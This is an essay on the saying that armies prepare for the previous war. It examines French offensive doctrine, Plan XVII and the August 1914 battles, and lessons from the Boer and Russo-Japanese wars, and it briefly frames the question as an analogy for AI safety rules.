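# Preparing for the previous war: French offensive doctrine before 1914, the Maginot Line, and AI safety rules built on today's language models

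## What it means to prepare for the previous war

A common saying holds that armies always prepare for the previous war, and it is usually illustrated with two French examples. In August 1914 the French army entered the First World War with a doctrine (an army's official teaching on how to fight) that relied on attack, and machine guns and artillery killed its soldiers in enormous numbers. In May 1940 it faced Germany with a doctrine of slow, tightly controlled fighting and with the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along the frontier, and France fell in about six weeks. In the usual interpretation, the generals of 1914 had prepared for the wars of the nineteenth century, and those of 1940 for the First World War. Haeghebaert (2020), writing for the US Army War College, states this familiar criticism with the "famously disastrous" Maginot Line as the example.

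Historians are less sure that the Germans drew the right lessons from 1914–18 and their opponents the wrong ones. *Military Lessons of the First World War*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, calls this view tempting but says it overlooks long and bitter debates inside every army. Most German officers also expected the next major war to be a long one.

A similar worry applies to safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), which are requirements that governments or developers set for building, testing or releasing AI systems. Many current rules are based on the language models of the 2020s, which developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text, code and actions. For instance, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and others rely on tests of what a model can do. If later systems lack the features these rules depend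 on, the rules might fail as the French preparations supposedly did. How much the French cases add to that worry depends on what actually went wrong in them.

### The saying is older than the Maginot Line

Garson O'Toole, who runs the Quote Investigator website, collects dated versions of the proverb in *Proverb Origin* (2026). The earliest is from November 1919, when Robert Blatchford complained that the ordinary statesman or military man "always prepares for the last war". Versions from the 1920s criticized visiting European statesmen, large fleets and even military correspondents. Generals became the usual target only in the early 1930s, and a French version appeared in October 1933. The saying was already in use before construction of the Maginot Line began in earnest in 1929, so the defeat of 1940 cannot have produced it.

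Before 1940, writers could apply the phrase to the other French case, the offensive doctrine of the years before 1914. *Generals are always fighting the last war* (Goranson, 2007) quotes a *Washington Post* column of November 1936 about the general staffs that had ignored Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker who foresaw trench warfare well before 1914. The columnist accused them of preparing for the last war, and added the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart's correction that they were preparing "for the war before the last."

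The Second World War made the phrase popular. Popik, in *Generals always fight the last war*, finds it in frequent use in the early 1940s, when it had also spread to other trades. A banking magazine of 1941 compared banks that guard against past experiences to armies that train for the last war, and by the end of the decade economists were accused of fighting the last depression. Winston Churchill wrote in 1948 that it was a joke in Britain that the War Office was always preparing for the last war. Lighter (2007), in the discussion *Generals are always fighting the last war*, traced the passage to Churchill's history of the war.

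When France collapsed, critics already had an explanation that people had been applying to soldiers and others for twenty years. It may still be right, but its popularity is not evidence for it.

### What an army prepares

"Preparation" covers several different things, and an army can be up to date in one and badly behind in another.

Tactics are how troops fight once they meet the enemy, such as how a company crosses open ground or when the guns open fire. Strategy is the use of armed force across a whole war to get what a government wants from it. Good tactics will not make up for a strategy that puts the army in the wrong place. Doctrine, as the term applies to the French army, deals mostly with how to fight, and officers learn it from regulations and exercises. A war plan sets out how an army will assemble and move at the start of a particular war against a particular enemy. A staff can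 rewrite its war plan in a year or two, but doctrine takes much longer to change because tens of thousands of officers follow it by reflex.

Mobilisation turns a peacetime army into a wartime one. The government calls up its reservists, men who have returned to civilian life after military service, and the railways carry them to their units and then to the frontier. Mobilisation could do much to decide a war. In 1870 the German states put about 1.1 million men into the field, while France could at first muster no more than 560,000. Most of the continent's armies concluded that they needed conscription and large numbers of reservists.

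"Reserve" can also mean the troops a commander keeps out of the line to send wherever the enemy breaks through or an attack succeeds. A country can have millions of reservists and still lack such troops where and when they are needed.

### A definition in two conditions

Behind any preparation there is a design scenario, the picture of the coming danger that the preparation is meant to deal with. An army has prepared for the previous war if two things are true:

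1. Its preparation depends on features of the last war. Take those features away and the preparation loses most of its value.
2. Those features do not hold in the next war.

The word "depends" matters because nearly everything an army does resembles what it did last time. Boots and field kitchens carry over from one war to the next without drawing criticism. But the value of a fort whose guns cover a single road depends heavily on whether the enemy comes down that road.

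Preparing for the previous war is not always a mistake. *Fighting The Last War, and the Next One*, an essay published in American Heritage in autumn 2001, points out that the lessons of the last war probably still apply where military technology is stable. It says that Marlborough and Wellington fought the last war very effectively. Preparing for the last war became a famous blunder only during the past century and a half, when weapons began to change quickly.

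The second condition is not enough by itself either, because armies can misjudge the next war without copying the last one. A historian's late 2009 post on HistoryNet gives the example of the US Army's tank destroyers. American doctrine in the Second World War held that tanks should avoid fighting other tanks and leave that job to a separate vehicle with a big gun and light armour. This idea was new, but it worked poorly, and the Americans dropped it after the war. The historian also finds a wide gap between doctrine and reality in all the armies that went to war after 1939, including the German army, which had trained for short campaigns and ended up in a global war of attrition. The historian concludes that all armies prepare for the last war in some sense, and that the real trouble is their mistaken ideas about the next one.

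If errors are that common, their size and the time available to correct them may matter more than whether they occur. The British historian Michael Howard took roughly this view in 1974, in a passage quoted in *Anticipating Contemporary War* (Echevarria, 2011). Howard was tempted to say that whatever doctrine the armed forces had, they had got it wrong, and that what mattered was their "capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives". The French army survived its mistakes of August 1914 and had four years to learn, but in 1940 it had only weeks.

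"The last war" can mean either the last major war an army fought itself or the latest war anyone fought. The difference is large for France in 1914, because its own last major war was its defeat by Prussia in 1870–71, while the newest evidence about firepower came from wars between other countries. The simplest choice is to use "the last war" for the army's own and treat the others as newer evidence. Liddell Hart's joke then makes sense, because a staff that disregards the latest foreign war is preparing for the one before it.

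### Failures that look similar

An army that misreads the last war builds on features that the war never had, so the first condition fails. Armies can easily make this mistake because they learn from what happened, and small differences could have changed the outcome. After heavy losses in their airborne assault on Crete in 1941, the Germans lost faith in large airborne operations, while the Western Allies thought them promising. Overt Defense's *Why is it so Hard to Learn from Wars?* (2022) uses the battle to explain an argument by the historian William C. Fuller. If the paratroopers had had a harness that let them jump with their rifles, German casualties might have been lower, and Germany could easily have drawn the opposite lesson.

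Ignoring newer evidence is a different fault. Jonathan Bailey's study of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, summarised in Modern War Institute's *What Is the US Military Preparing For?*, describes foreign observers who identified seemingly every tactical lesson the war offered. They published their findings, and many lobbied their own armies to adapt, but the armies often ignored them. Such an army may well meet both conditions, because an army that ignores new evidence will probably keep relying on old evidence. But the remedy is different. Telling its officers to think less about the past would not help, because the information they need is already in their own files.

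In a chapter of *Strategic Logic and Political Rationality* (2004), edited by Lee and Walling, Fuller names two habits of mind that lie behind these errors. "Linear projection" is the assumption that the next war will continue the pattern of recent ones. The "significant exception" is the opposite habit of dismissing a war as too peculiar to teach anything. The proverb is a warning against the first, but someone who took it too much to heart could easily slide into the second.

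The American military historian Williamson Murray goes further and calls it a myth that armies do badly because they have studied the last war too closely. In *Thinking about Innovation* (2001), quoted in Woodford's *The Uncongenial Lessons of Past Conflicts* (2016), he says that military organisations mostly study what makes them feel comfortable, and then have to relearn in combat, usually with heavy losses, what was already plain when the last war ended. If he is right, the proverb has the cause backwards, and armies would have done better by studying the last war more honestly. But his claim is a broad generalisation, and the two French defeats could easily have different causes.

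### Two armies with one plan

An army may also have reasoned well and lost anyway. Suppose two countries each have a hostile neighbour, and in both places heavy guns decided the last war while the front moved a few kilometres a month. Both armies now adopt the same plan: more heavy guns, with infantry advancing behind them in short steps. The first army adopts it out of habit.

The second adopts it after a study. Its staff puts the chance of another slow war at 70 per cent, because the neighbour is short of fuel and lorries. In a slow war the old plan would win nine times in ten, and in a fast war twice in ten. A rival plan with mobile troops would win five times in ten in a slow war and six in ten in a fast one. (The numbers are invented.) The chances of victory are then:

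- old plan: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69
- mobile plan: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

On these figures, the staff should keep the old plan, as it should whenever a slow war is more likely than not. Both neighbours then find fuel, attack fast and win.

Under the definition, both armies prepared for the previous war, because they had the same plan and it depended on features that no longer existed. So the two conditions describe how well a preparation fits a war, and leave open whether anyone reasoned badly. People who quote the proverb usually mean both that the preparation did not fit and that someone reasoned badly, but only the first army deserves the second criticism.

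The second may deserve some of it as well. Its 70 per cent assumes that the kind of war doesn't depend on the defence, but a neighbour who can watch the heavy guns arriving has good reason to look for a fast war. Such a neighbour is an adaptive opponent, one who sees a defence and chooses a way round it. If he can choose freely, the old plan wins two times in ten and the mobile plan at least five, so the mobile plan becomes the better one. A careful forecast would have to estimate how much choice the neighbour had. This question mattered between the wars, when Germany had good reason to want a different kind of war from the last. Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, concluded, as 1914-1918-online recounts, that a small professional force could use speed to beat larger conscript armies before they had fully mobilised.

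Hindsight makes it hard to tell an army that reasoned badly from one that reasoned well and still lost. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to people, along with their outcomes, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still tended to rate the thinking as worse when the result was bad. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692, found the effect again. People who read about the French army usually know how 1914 and 1940 turned out. To show that its leaders reasoned badly, a historian needs evidence from before the defeat: what the staff knew, which alternatives it weighed, and whether it considered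 how the Germans would respond.

### The chronology, 1870 to 1940

| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–71 | Franco-Prussian War | Prussia and its German allies defeat France, which loses Alsace and part of Lorraine |
| 1899–1902 | Boer War | British troops in South Africa attack defenders armed with modern magazine rifles |
| 1904–05 | Russo-Japanese War | Japan defeats Russia after costly assaults on trenches and machine guns |
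| August 1914 | First World War begins | France takes the offensive under its war plan, Plan XVII |
| 1918 | Movement returns to the Western Front | Germany attacks in March, the Allies from the summer; armistice in November |
| 1929 | Main work on the Maginot Line begins | France starts to fortify its north-eastern frontier |
| March 1936 | Rhineland crisis | German troops enter the zone that the Treaty of Versailles had closed to them |
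| May 1940 | Battle of France | Germany attacks France and the Low Countries; France surrenders in June |

When France went to war in August 1914, the Franco-Prussian War had been over for forty-three years, and few serving French officers had fought in it. By May 1940, less than twenty-two years had passed since the armistice of 1918, and the senior officers had lived through trench warfare themselves. On those grounds alone, the charge that France prepared for the previous war is more plausible for 1940 than for 1914.

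## The French doctrine of attack before 1914

When the French army went to war in August 1914, it had studied its defeat by Prussia and its German allies for forty years, and much of its doctrine was a reaction against how it had fought that war. In 1870 French generals had too often waited in good positions for the Prussians to come to them. Their successors resolved to attack, and by 1914 this resolve had shaped the army's regulations, war plan and choice of guns.

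### What the French learned from 1870

France's defeat in the Franco-Prussian War had several plausible causes. The German states put about twice as many men into the field at the start, and they had better artillery and a better staff. But the explanation that shaped French doctrine was that France had lost because its army had been passive.

Ferdinand Foch, who would command the Allied armies in 1918, set out this view in *The Principles of War*, his published lectures from around 1900 at the French staff college. He complained that the generals of 1870 sought positions, such as Froeschwiller or the forest of Haye, and expected each in turn to save the country. In his account, they decided to cross the Rhine without settling where, when or with what. They also lost sight of battle itself, arranging their troops as if for a parade and giving little thought to the enemy or the attack that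 would defeat him.

Foch took part of this diagnosis from a German writer, Colmar von der Goltz. Goltz wrote that the French had closely followed the war of 1866, in which Prussia defeated Austria, and had attributed the result to the Prussian rifle. They then bought a formidable new rifle and concluded that they should stay on the defensive and shoot. Goltz thought this doctrine had ruined the spirit of the French troops and cost them the war of 1870. If he was right, the French had already prepared for the previous war once, by relying too much on defensive fire. The doctrine of 1914 began as a correction of that mistake.

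The correction was selective, because an army facing twice its own numbers will often look passive, whatever its commanders believe. The war of 1870 had also shown what the new rifles did to attackers. At Saint-Privat, on 18 August 1870, the Prussian Guard lost about 8,000 men in an afternoon while advancing up an open slope. The Germans still won the battle, so a French officer could choose to count it as a success for the attack.

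Foch knew the objection that modern firepower would defeat attacks, and answered that peacetime evidence misleads. He said umpires on manoeuvres would give the battle of the Alma to the Russians, because the heights they held look impossible to storm, yet the French stormed them in 1854. He thought target practice misled too, since the percentage of hits on a range makes every attack look hopeless. He had a point, because neither a range nor an exercise can reproduce fear. But most of the Russians at the Alma had muzzle-loading muskets, so the battle can't show much about attacks on magazine rifles. Foch himself warned his students against outdated methods, telling them not to travel by coach in the century of railways.

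### From lectures to regulations

Before Foch, Captain Georges Gilbert, a military critic of the 1880s and 1890s, had urged the army to return to the offensive warfare of Napoleon. In *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), the American political scientist Van Evera quotes Gilbert's claim that the offensive "doubles the energy of the troops" and fixes the commander's mind on a single objective. Van Evera uses the phrase "cult of the offensive" for the belief, widespread in Europe before 1914, that attack was the stronger form of war even against modern firepower. Historians dispute the label, but General Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French army in 1914, used the same words in his memoirs and admitted that the belief had been somewhat unreasoning.

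Colonel Louis Loyzeau de Grandmaison addressed the narrower question of how much a commander should know before he attacks. In February 1911, as head of the general staff's operations bureau, he gave two lectures to staff officers in which he criticised the habit of probing for the enemy with advance guards while the main body waited for a clear picture. He argued that a commander who waits hands the initiative to his opponent, and that a fast, violent attack protects an army better than caution because an enemy under attack has no time to carry out his own plans.

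StrategyPage's *Planning for "The Day"* says Grandmaison's influence peaked at about the time Joffre became chief of staff, later in 1911. It adds that Foch and Philippe Pétain, then a colonel, understood how fighting spirit and firepower had to work together, while many other officers forgot the firepower. That distinction matters to Foch's defenders because, according to *Unjustly Accused*, an article in his defense, many writers have blamed him above anyone else for the losses of 1914.

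Grandmaison helped to draft the regulations of October 1913 on the handling of armies and corps. Regulations for field service followed in December, and a new infantry manual in April 1914. The best-known sentence holds that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". Van Evera credits it to Joffre in 1912, but historians more often cite it from the introduction to the October regulations. Under the new rules a commander had to:

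- seize the initiative at the outset, find the enemy's main force and attack it;
- stand on the defensive only where this freed troops for an attack elsewhere;
- press an attack to the end once it had begun, with the bayonet as the infantry's last argument;
- accept heavy losses, since victory would go to the side with the stronger will, whichever side had suffered more.

The artillery rules matched the doctrine of attack. Colonel Michel Goya, a historian of the French army, writes in Les Chemins de la mémoire (2014), a magazine of the French defence ministry, that the 1910 regulations had field batteries support the infantry's assault as it went in, rather than prepare it by bombarding the defenders first.

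Some officers disagreed with the doctrine but were careful about saying so. General Charles Lanrezac, who led the Fifth Army in 1914, once opened a staff college lecture by saying, "If the doors are firmly shut, I shall discuss the defensive."

The charge of preparing for the previous war fits this doctrine only in part. The French set out to reverse their tactics of 1870, but they still expected the first great battles to decide the next war within weeks, as they had in that war. Foch argued that the war had to be short because a mass army takes men from every trade and the country cannot do without them for long. His argument was fairly good but wrong, and nearly everyone in Europe made the same mistake.

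### Foch's arithmetic

Foch also offered a proof. Better firearms, he wrote, must in the end add strength to "a cleverly conducted attack". An attacker can choose his spot and gather more rifles there than the defender has, so if each rifle improves, the side with more rifles gains more. He supposed that 2,000 men attack 1,000:

| | One shot a minute | Ten shots a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' bullets per minute | 2,000 | 20,000 |
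| Defenders' bullets per minute | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Attackers' surplus | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ratio of attackers' fire to defenders' | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The first three rows are Foch's, and he concluded from the third that the attacker's superiority in fire grows quickly as weapons improve. Van Evera presents this as an argument about machine guns, but Foch's example is about rifles.

The subtraction is correct, but the last row shows that the attackers have gained nothing relative to the defenders. They fire twice as many bullets in both cases because they have twice as many men, and their surplus grows only because both sides are shooting more.

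The sum also leaves out cover. Attackers have to cross open ground, while defenders can lie in a trench or behind a wall. Suppose, using invented rates, that one bullet in a hundred hits when fired at a man in the open, and one in a thousand when fired at a man under cover. Suppose also that the advance takes five minutes, that the attackers keep up their full rate of fire even while moving, and that casualties don't reduce either side's fire.

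- At one shot a minute, the defenders fire 5,000 bullets and hit about 50 attackers. The attackers fire 10,000 and hit about 10 defenders.
- At ten shots a minute, the defenders fire 50,000 bullets and hit about 500 attackers. The attackers fire 100,000 and hit about 100 defenders.

With the slower rifle, 1,950 attackers arrive to fight 990 defenders. With the faster one, 500 attackers, a quarter of the force, are dead or wounded before the hand-to-hand fighting starts. (Allowing for the fall in fire as men are hit lowers this only to about 480.) The attackers lose five men for each defender in both cases, but with the faster rifle more men on both sides are hit during the advance, which still takes five minutes. At forty shots a minute, the same calculation gives 2,000 hits, enough to account for the entire attacking force.

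In *Des principes de la guerre*, the French edition of the lectures, Foch (1911) did concede that the battlefield now began 5,000 or 6,000 metres from the enemy's position and that the attackers would suffer badly on the way. He concluded that they could not economise on men. This makes sense in the example above, because the defenders fire the same number of bullets whether 2,000 men are coming or 3,000, and more of the 3,000 will get through. But it depends on the hit rate staying at one in a hundred. If the extra men walk closer together, a bullet that misses one of them is more likely to hit another.

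### General Michel's proposal

Doctrine settled how the army would fight, and in 1911 General Victor Michel was responsible for deciding where. He was vice-president of the Conseil supérieur de la guerre, the army's highest council, and would command in a war. According to Kiesling's *Strategic Thinking* (2010), Michel had inherited Plan XVI, which assumed that the Germans would cut across only the eastern corner of Belgium to get round the French left in Lorraine. He believed that they would drive much deeper, so he wanted to spread the French armies along the Belgian frontier as well and counter-attack with his own left wing.

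The regular army did not have enough men for a line that long, so Michel proposed pairing each active regiment with one of reservists in a double-sized unit. The council rejected the plan unanimously. One general called Michel a "looney" and said there was nothing to consider. The war minister, Adolphe Messimy, presumably leaked the minutes to the press. Messimy then removed Michel from his post.

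The Germans did drive deep into Belgium in 1914, and they did send reservists into battle beside their regulars. Nobody can know whether Michel's plan would have saved France. It would have stretched the army over a very long front, and Joffre's memoirs list serious technical problems with mixing regular and reserve regiments. Michel also lacked standing, because he appeared to owe his rank to republican politicians. The council may have had good reasons to turn him down, but Kiesling complains that its members hardly discussed any, even though Michel had pointed to a real gap in the existing plan.

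### What Plan XVII was

Joffre took over in the summer of 1911, and he too came to expect the Germans to enter Belgium. In February 1912 he asked the government for permission to enter it first. Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, refused because he feared that a French invasion would push Belgium towards Germany and keep Britain out of the war. Joffre's staff then produced Plan XVII, the war plan in force in August 1914.

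Older histories describe Plan XVII as a blind charge into Lorraine. Stewart (1967), in *Lanrezac, Joffre, and Plan XVII*, blames Joffre's "blindness and strategic inadequacy" for much of France's losses in the opening battles. More recently, Robert Doughty, in *Pyrrhic Victory* (2005), and Kiesling, who draws on his work, have treated it as a deployment plan that fixed how the army would mobilise and where it would assemble but left the direction of attack open. Joffre expected to choose the direction on about the tenth or eleventh day of mobilisation, once he could see what the Germans were doing. The three possible axes were in southern Lorraine, in northern Lorraine, and towards Neufchâteau in Belgium. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914* supports this account with the papers of General de Castelnau, Joffre's deputy before the war, which contain elements of an unfinished plan of operations.

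Joffre thought the Germans would most likely come through Belgium. His First and Second Armies would make a feint in Alsace and Lorraine while the Third and Fourth struck north-east into the flank of the German advance. Doughty points out that the further the Germans went into Belgium, the more exposed their centre would be. Liddell Hart had mocked this idea because it required the Germans to take the difficult route through the Ardennes. If they crossed the Meuse and came round further west, the French attack would miss their strongest forces and leave little in their way.

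Lanrezac, whose Fifth Army held the left, saw this danger and wrote to Joffre about it on 31 July 1914. He got no reply and assumed that Joffre had a better plan, too secret to share. The assumption was understandable, because Joffre told his army commanders very little. On 3 August, at the commanders' last meeting with Joffre before they left for the front, General Dubail of the First Army asked for reinforcements for his attack in Alsace. Joffre refused, saying "that's your plan, not mine." He did not reveal his intentions until 8 August.

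France had a diplomatic reason to attack. It had fewer people than Germany and counted on Russia to attack from the east. In August 1911 the Russians promised to do so on the fifteenth day of mobilisation, and France lent them money for railways that would bring their troops to the frontier sooner. But Joffre could hardly expect Russia to attack alone. He reasoned that if the French stood still, the Germans might beat Russia first and then turn on an isolated France. Michel's defensive plan had not counted on a Russian attack, because he had allowed for a war without the help of a major continental ally.

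On this revised account, Joffre did not mean to run blindly into Lorraine, but he was still not cautious. In a passage that Van Evera quotes, Joffre explained that he had decided beforehand only that he would attack with everything he had. He had left the direction open. The Russian alliance explains why France had to attack early, but it gave no reason to send infantry forward without artillery preparation. A more careful offensive would have met France's commitment to Russia just as well.

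In *An Institutional Battle*, an undergraduate thesis, Esperne (2023) defends the plan more boldly, arguing that it had real potential but that a hesitant civilian government, influenced by a left that distrusted the army, doomed it before the fighting began. The government's refusal over Belgium did limit Joffre's planning, but it doesn't explain the defeats very well, because by 22 August French armies had entered Belgium, found the Germans and lost.

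### The shortage of heavy guns

The French field gun of 1914 was the 75 mm, which was mobile and fired very fast on a flat trajectory. It was probably the best gun of its kind for open warfare, but the French had almost no other artillery. The Germans had a similar light gun of 77 mm and also good medium howitzers, which outranged the 75. Howitzers throw a heavier shell in a high arc, so they can stand behind one hill and hit troops behind another.

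According to Kiesling, Joffre asked for a light howitzer and a heavier field gun from the moment he joined the council in 1910. The artillery branch reported directly to the war minister and did not have to obey Joffre. When he invited private manufacturers to submit prototypes and arranged his own trials, the branch blocked the contracts. Parliament eventually voted the money for 220 howitzers of 105 mm from the Creusot works, but the artillery branch cut the order to 36.

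In 1913 General Ruffey described the German advantage in artillery as crushing. Yet in January 1914 Joffre gave the council a positive report on the artillery balance. He explained afterwards that most units would have to fight without heavy guns for a long time, so it had seemed better for morale to call such guns sometimes necessary than always indispensable.

Joffre, the most important believer in the offensive, spent years trying to buy the howitzers that his offensives needed, so the French did not simply believe in courage and the 75. He lost the dispute inside the bureaucracy and then kept quiet about the result. An officer who heard only the official view in 1914 would have had little reason to think that the army still lacked the howitzers to fight as its regulations prescribed.

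### The Battle of the Frontiers

French troops entered Alsace on 7 August, and the First Army began its offensive in Lorraine a week later. Goya describes how the 13th Infantry Division attacked the village of Plaine on 14 August. Its men made repeated frontal bayonet charges against machine guns and howitzers until four in the afternoon, and all of them failed. Then two groups of 75 mm guns took up positions opposite the village and, against the regulations, bombarded it before the next assault. Part of the infantry held the Germans in front while the rest went round the side, and the Germans had to withdraw.

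The main French attack came in the Ardennes. On 22 August the Third and Fourth Armies were marching north-east through hilly woodland in morning fog when they ran into two German armies. History of War's *22 August 1914* describes how German artillery shattered the Third Army's advance guard, while the Fourth Army attacked strong positions and suffered heavy losses. The Fourth Army's 3rd Colonial Division alone lost 11,000 men. By 24 August Joffre had given up trying to break the German centre, and his armies were in retreat.

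The usual figure for French deaths on 22 August 1914 is 27,000, which would make it the deadliest day in French military history. About 19,000 British soldiers died on the first day of the Somme in 1916. Gibbo (2008), a contributor to an online forum on the war, traced the French figure through Hew Strachan's history of the war to a book on the Marne by Henry Contamine. Contamine wrote that some 40,000 Frenchmen were mortally wounded between 20 and 23 August, 27,000 of them on the 22nd. He gave no reference, though his bibliography includes the army's archives.

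Later writers use the figure of 40,000 for different counts of the dead. *August 22, 1914*, an AFP report published by Dunya News, gives it as the number of French dead from 20 to 25 August. *Les Chemins de la mémoire* gives it as the number of dead on both sides on 22 August alone, including 13,000 Germans, while AFP puts German losses at about 10,000. The figure of 27,000 is consistent with both accounts, but both probably derive from Contamine, so they don't confirm it independently. His figure is best read as a historian's estimate.

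Casualty figures for the whole of August differ because they cover different groups. According to a passage from Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, reproduced on the blog All in One Boat, the French official history gives 206,515 killed, wounded and missing. That total excludes officers, garrisons and territorial divisions, and Tuchman reports a belief that the true total was nearer 300,000. *Unjustly Accused* gives just over 210,000, including 4,778 officers, which matches the official total with officers added. Strachan gives 290,000 casualties by 29 August, including 75,000 dead. Goya's count of the dead is similar, at 80,000 between 13 and 30 August.

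### How much was the doctrine's fault?

Van Evera shows that every major European army, including Germany's, had an offensive doctrine by 1914. A belief in attack therefore cannot by itself explain why the French lost at least twice as many men as the Germans on 22 August. Specific French rules explain more, above all the assault without preparatory fire. Plaine is good evidence for this, because the same division failed all day while it followed the regulations and succeeded when it broke them.

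The 8th Infantry Regiment had a similar experience at Dinant on 15 August, when German machine guns caught it advancing in lines with the men one pace apart. Its commander broke the companies into small groups that moved independently, and batteries went forward to silence the machine guns. Crowding was partly responsible for the losses before that change, and Foch left it out of his sum.

It is harder to tell whether the doctrine caused poor reconnaissance. On 25 August, General Fayolle wrote in his notebook about a disaster at Hoéville, where his 70th Division had attacked with far too many men in line and without scouts, patrols or preparatory fire. He called it madness ("C'est fou") and could not understand how it had happened. The next day he advanced slowly, by bounds, after reconnaissance and under the protection of all his artillery. Grandmaison had taught officers not to wait for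 information, and some may have taken this as permission not to scout. But Fayolle's astonishment suggests that he considered scouting ordinary good practice, which his troops had failed to follow. The attack at Hoéville could have resulted from either the doctrine or a lapse in training.

Joffre blamed his commanders. He said that he had struck in the right place with superior numbers, and that they had failed because they understood the new doctrine imperfectly and clung to routine. This explanation obviously served his interests, but it is partly true. The October regulations were about nine months old when the war began and the infantry manual less than four, so most reservists can never have practised either. But bayonet charges without artillery preparation look more like obedience to the new rules than a misunderstanding of them.

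Misjudging the German use of reserves was a separate failure. Joffre's plan assumed that if the Germans sent a strong force deep into Belgium, they could not also be strong in the centre. That would have been true if they had attacked with their regular troops alone. Because they put reserve units into the front line too, they could be strong in both places, and the French attack in the Ardennes met two full armies. French intelligence had obtained German documents in April 1914 that described this use of reservists, but Joffre still did not expect it in the main offensive. This mistake had little to do with the merits of attack. A defensive army that made it would also have had too few troops on its left, though it would probably have lost fewer men.

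No one can divide the 27,000 dead among these causes, because their effects combined. A column that marches into an unexpected enemy loses more men if its officers order a charge, and still more if only the enemy has howitzers. Roughly speaking, the French had to retreat mainly because they had misjudged the reserves, while the tactical rules and the missing guns mainly explain why so many men died before the retreat.

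The tactical part was by far the easiest to correct. Goya argues that the army changed more in the two weeks before the battle of the Marne, which began on 5 September, than in the three years before the war. Gunners searched post offices and private houses for telephone equipment so that observers near the front could direct batteries that were out of sight. Commanders took heavy guns from the fortresses at Verdun and Épinal. By the time of the Marne, the 13th Division could deliver four times as much fire per kilometre of front as in its first battles.

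The French stopped the Germans there, and Joffre wrote that he won largely because his armies were no longer those of the first days of the war. Goya agrees, but he also lists German weaknesses that better French tactics had not caused. The German high command was too far from the front, supplies were running short, and two army corps had left for East Prussia, where the Russians had attacked as Joffre had hoped they would.

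## Why armies favoured attack despite evidence of firepower

Between 1899 and 1913, armies in South Africa, Manchuria and the Balkans fought with magazine rifles, quick-firing artillery and machine guns, and officers from the great powers observed them. Staff officers studied the evidence from these wars closely, and it was mixed. Van Evera gives a simpler account, writing that Europeans "largely overlooked" what the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown about the strength of defenders. On this view, the French of 1914 failed to use evidence much newer than that of 1870.

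### The British in South Africa

The Boers were farmers of mainly Dutch descent whose two republics went to war with Britain in October 1899. On 11 December, at Magersfontein, Lord Methuen sent about 15,000 British troops against some 8,500 Boers blocking the way to the besieged town of Kimberley. British guns had shelled the hills the afternoon before, but did the Boers little harm because their trenches were on the flat ground in front. The Highland Brigade marched up by night, packed close together so that nobody would get lost, and was still packed together about 400 yards from the trenches when the Boers opened fire. The survivors lay in the open for most of the day and then fell back. The British lost about 950 men and the Boers about 250.

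Four days later, General Redvers Buller tried to cross the Tugela river at Colenso with roughly 20,000 men. Perhaps 5,000 Boers held the far bank from hidden trenches. Buller lost about 1,100 men and ten guns, while Boer losses were around 40.

The British won the Boer War, even though the fighting in 1899 had suggested that frontal attacks no longer worked. Early in 1900 Lord Roberts brought up a much larger force and went round the Boer positions. The Boers from Magersfontein retreated to Paardeberg, where another frontal attack failed and the British lost about 1,300 men in a day. The British then surrounded and shelled the Boer camp, and about 4,000 Boers surrendered nine days after the attack. The war showed that rifle fire from trenches could stop a frontal attack, but also that an army could lose by staying in its trenches. French officers already believed that their own army had lost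 in this way in 1870.

In December 1904 the French responded to the British defeats with new infantry regulations that replaced dense lines with small groups, which covered each other with fire as they advanced. Critics thought the new caution excessive and mocked it as "Transvaalitis", after one of the Boer republics. They argued that scattered conscripts would be unable to hear their officers and would lie down and stay there.

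Armies could also easily treat South Africa as a special case. The Boers were mounted marksmen fighting in clear air on open grassland, and nobody expected to face such an enemy in Lorraine. Fuller calls this kind of dismissal the "significant exception". The Russo-Japanese War, which came next, seemed a better guide. Nordlund (2013) describes it as the British popular press's first concrete example of warfare between two modern militaries.

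### Bloch's forecast

Ivan Bloch published his forecast in 1898, in six volumes with many figures on weapons, casualties and public finance. *The Great War* (2016) summarises his argument that defenders in deep trenches, protected by barbed wire and armed with machine guns and rapid-fire cannon, would always have the advantage. A war between great powers would therefore become a long stalemate, and their economies would collapse before their armies could win. According to 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War*, Bloch anticipated "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations."

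He was right about the trenches, and about the Western Front for more than three years. He was also largely right about the politics, since the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman monarchies all fell during the war or soon after it. He was less accurate about the economics. He thought modern states could not finance such a war or feed their people through it, but they managed for years by borrowing, printing money, rationing and putting women into factories. "Always" was also too strong, because in 1918 attackers on both sides got the front moving again.

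Bloch's economic argument could also make a general keener to attack. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff until 1906, wrote in 1909 that nations dependent on uninterrupted trade and industry could not sustain a long war. He concluded that the army had to win quickly, which meant attacking. Foch argued in much the same way that the next war had to be short.

### What observers took from Manchuria

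Japan attacked Russia in February 1904, and in August its Third Army, under General Nogi, tried to storm the Russian naval base at Port Arthur. About 50,000 Japanese attacked forts and trenches protected by wire and machine guns. In six days they lost some 16,000 men and took two outlying works. They then dug trenches towards the forts and laid mines under the walls, and from October they shelled the garrison with 280 mm howitzers brought from Japan's coastal defences. In early December, after more assaults with heavy losses, they took 203 Metre Hill, from which they could direct the howitzers onto the Russian ships in the harbour. Port Arthur surrendered on 2 January 1905. Nearly 60,000 Japanese had been killed or wounded in the siege, about twice the Russian figure.

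The armies in the field had a similar experience. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Manchurian Campaign*, Japan had called up 65,000 men by the end of September 1904 to replace losses in its infantry divisions. At Mukden in February and March 1905, the Japanese attacked again, lost about 70,000 men, and forced the Russians to retreat by threatening to outflank them.

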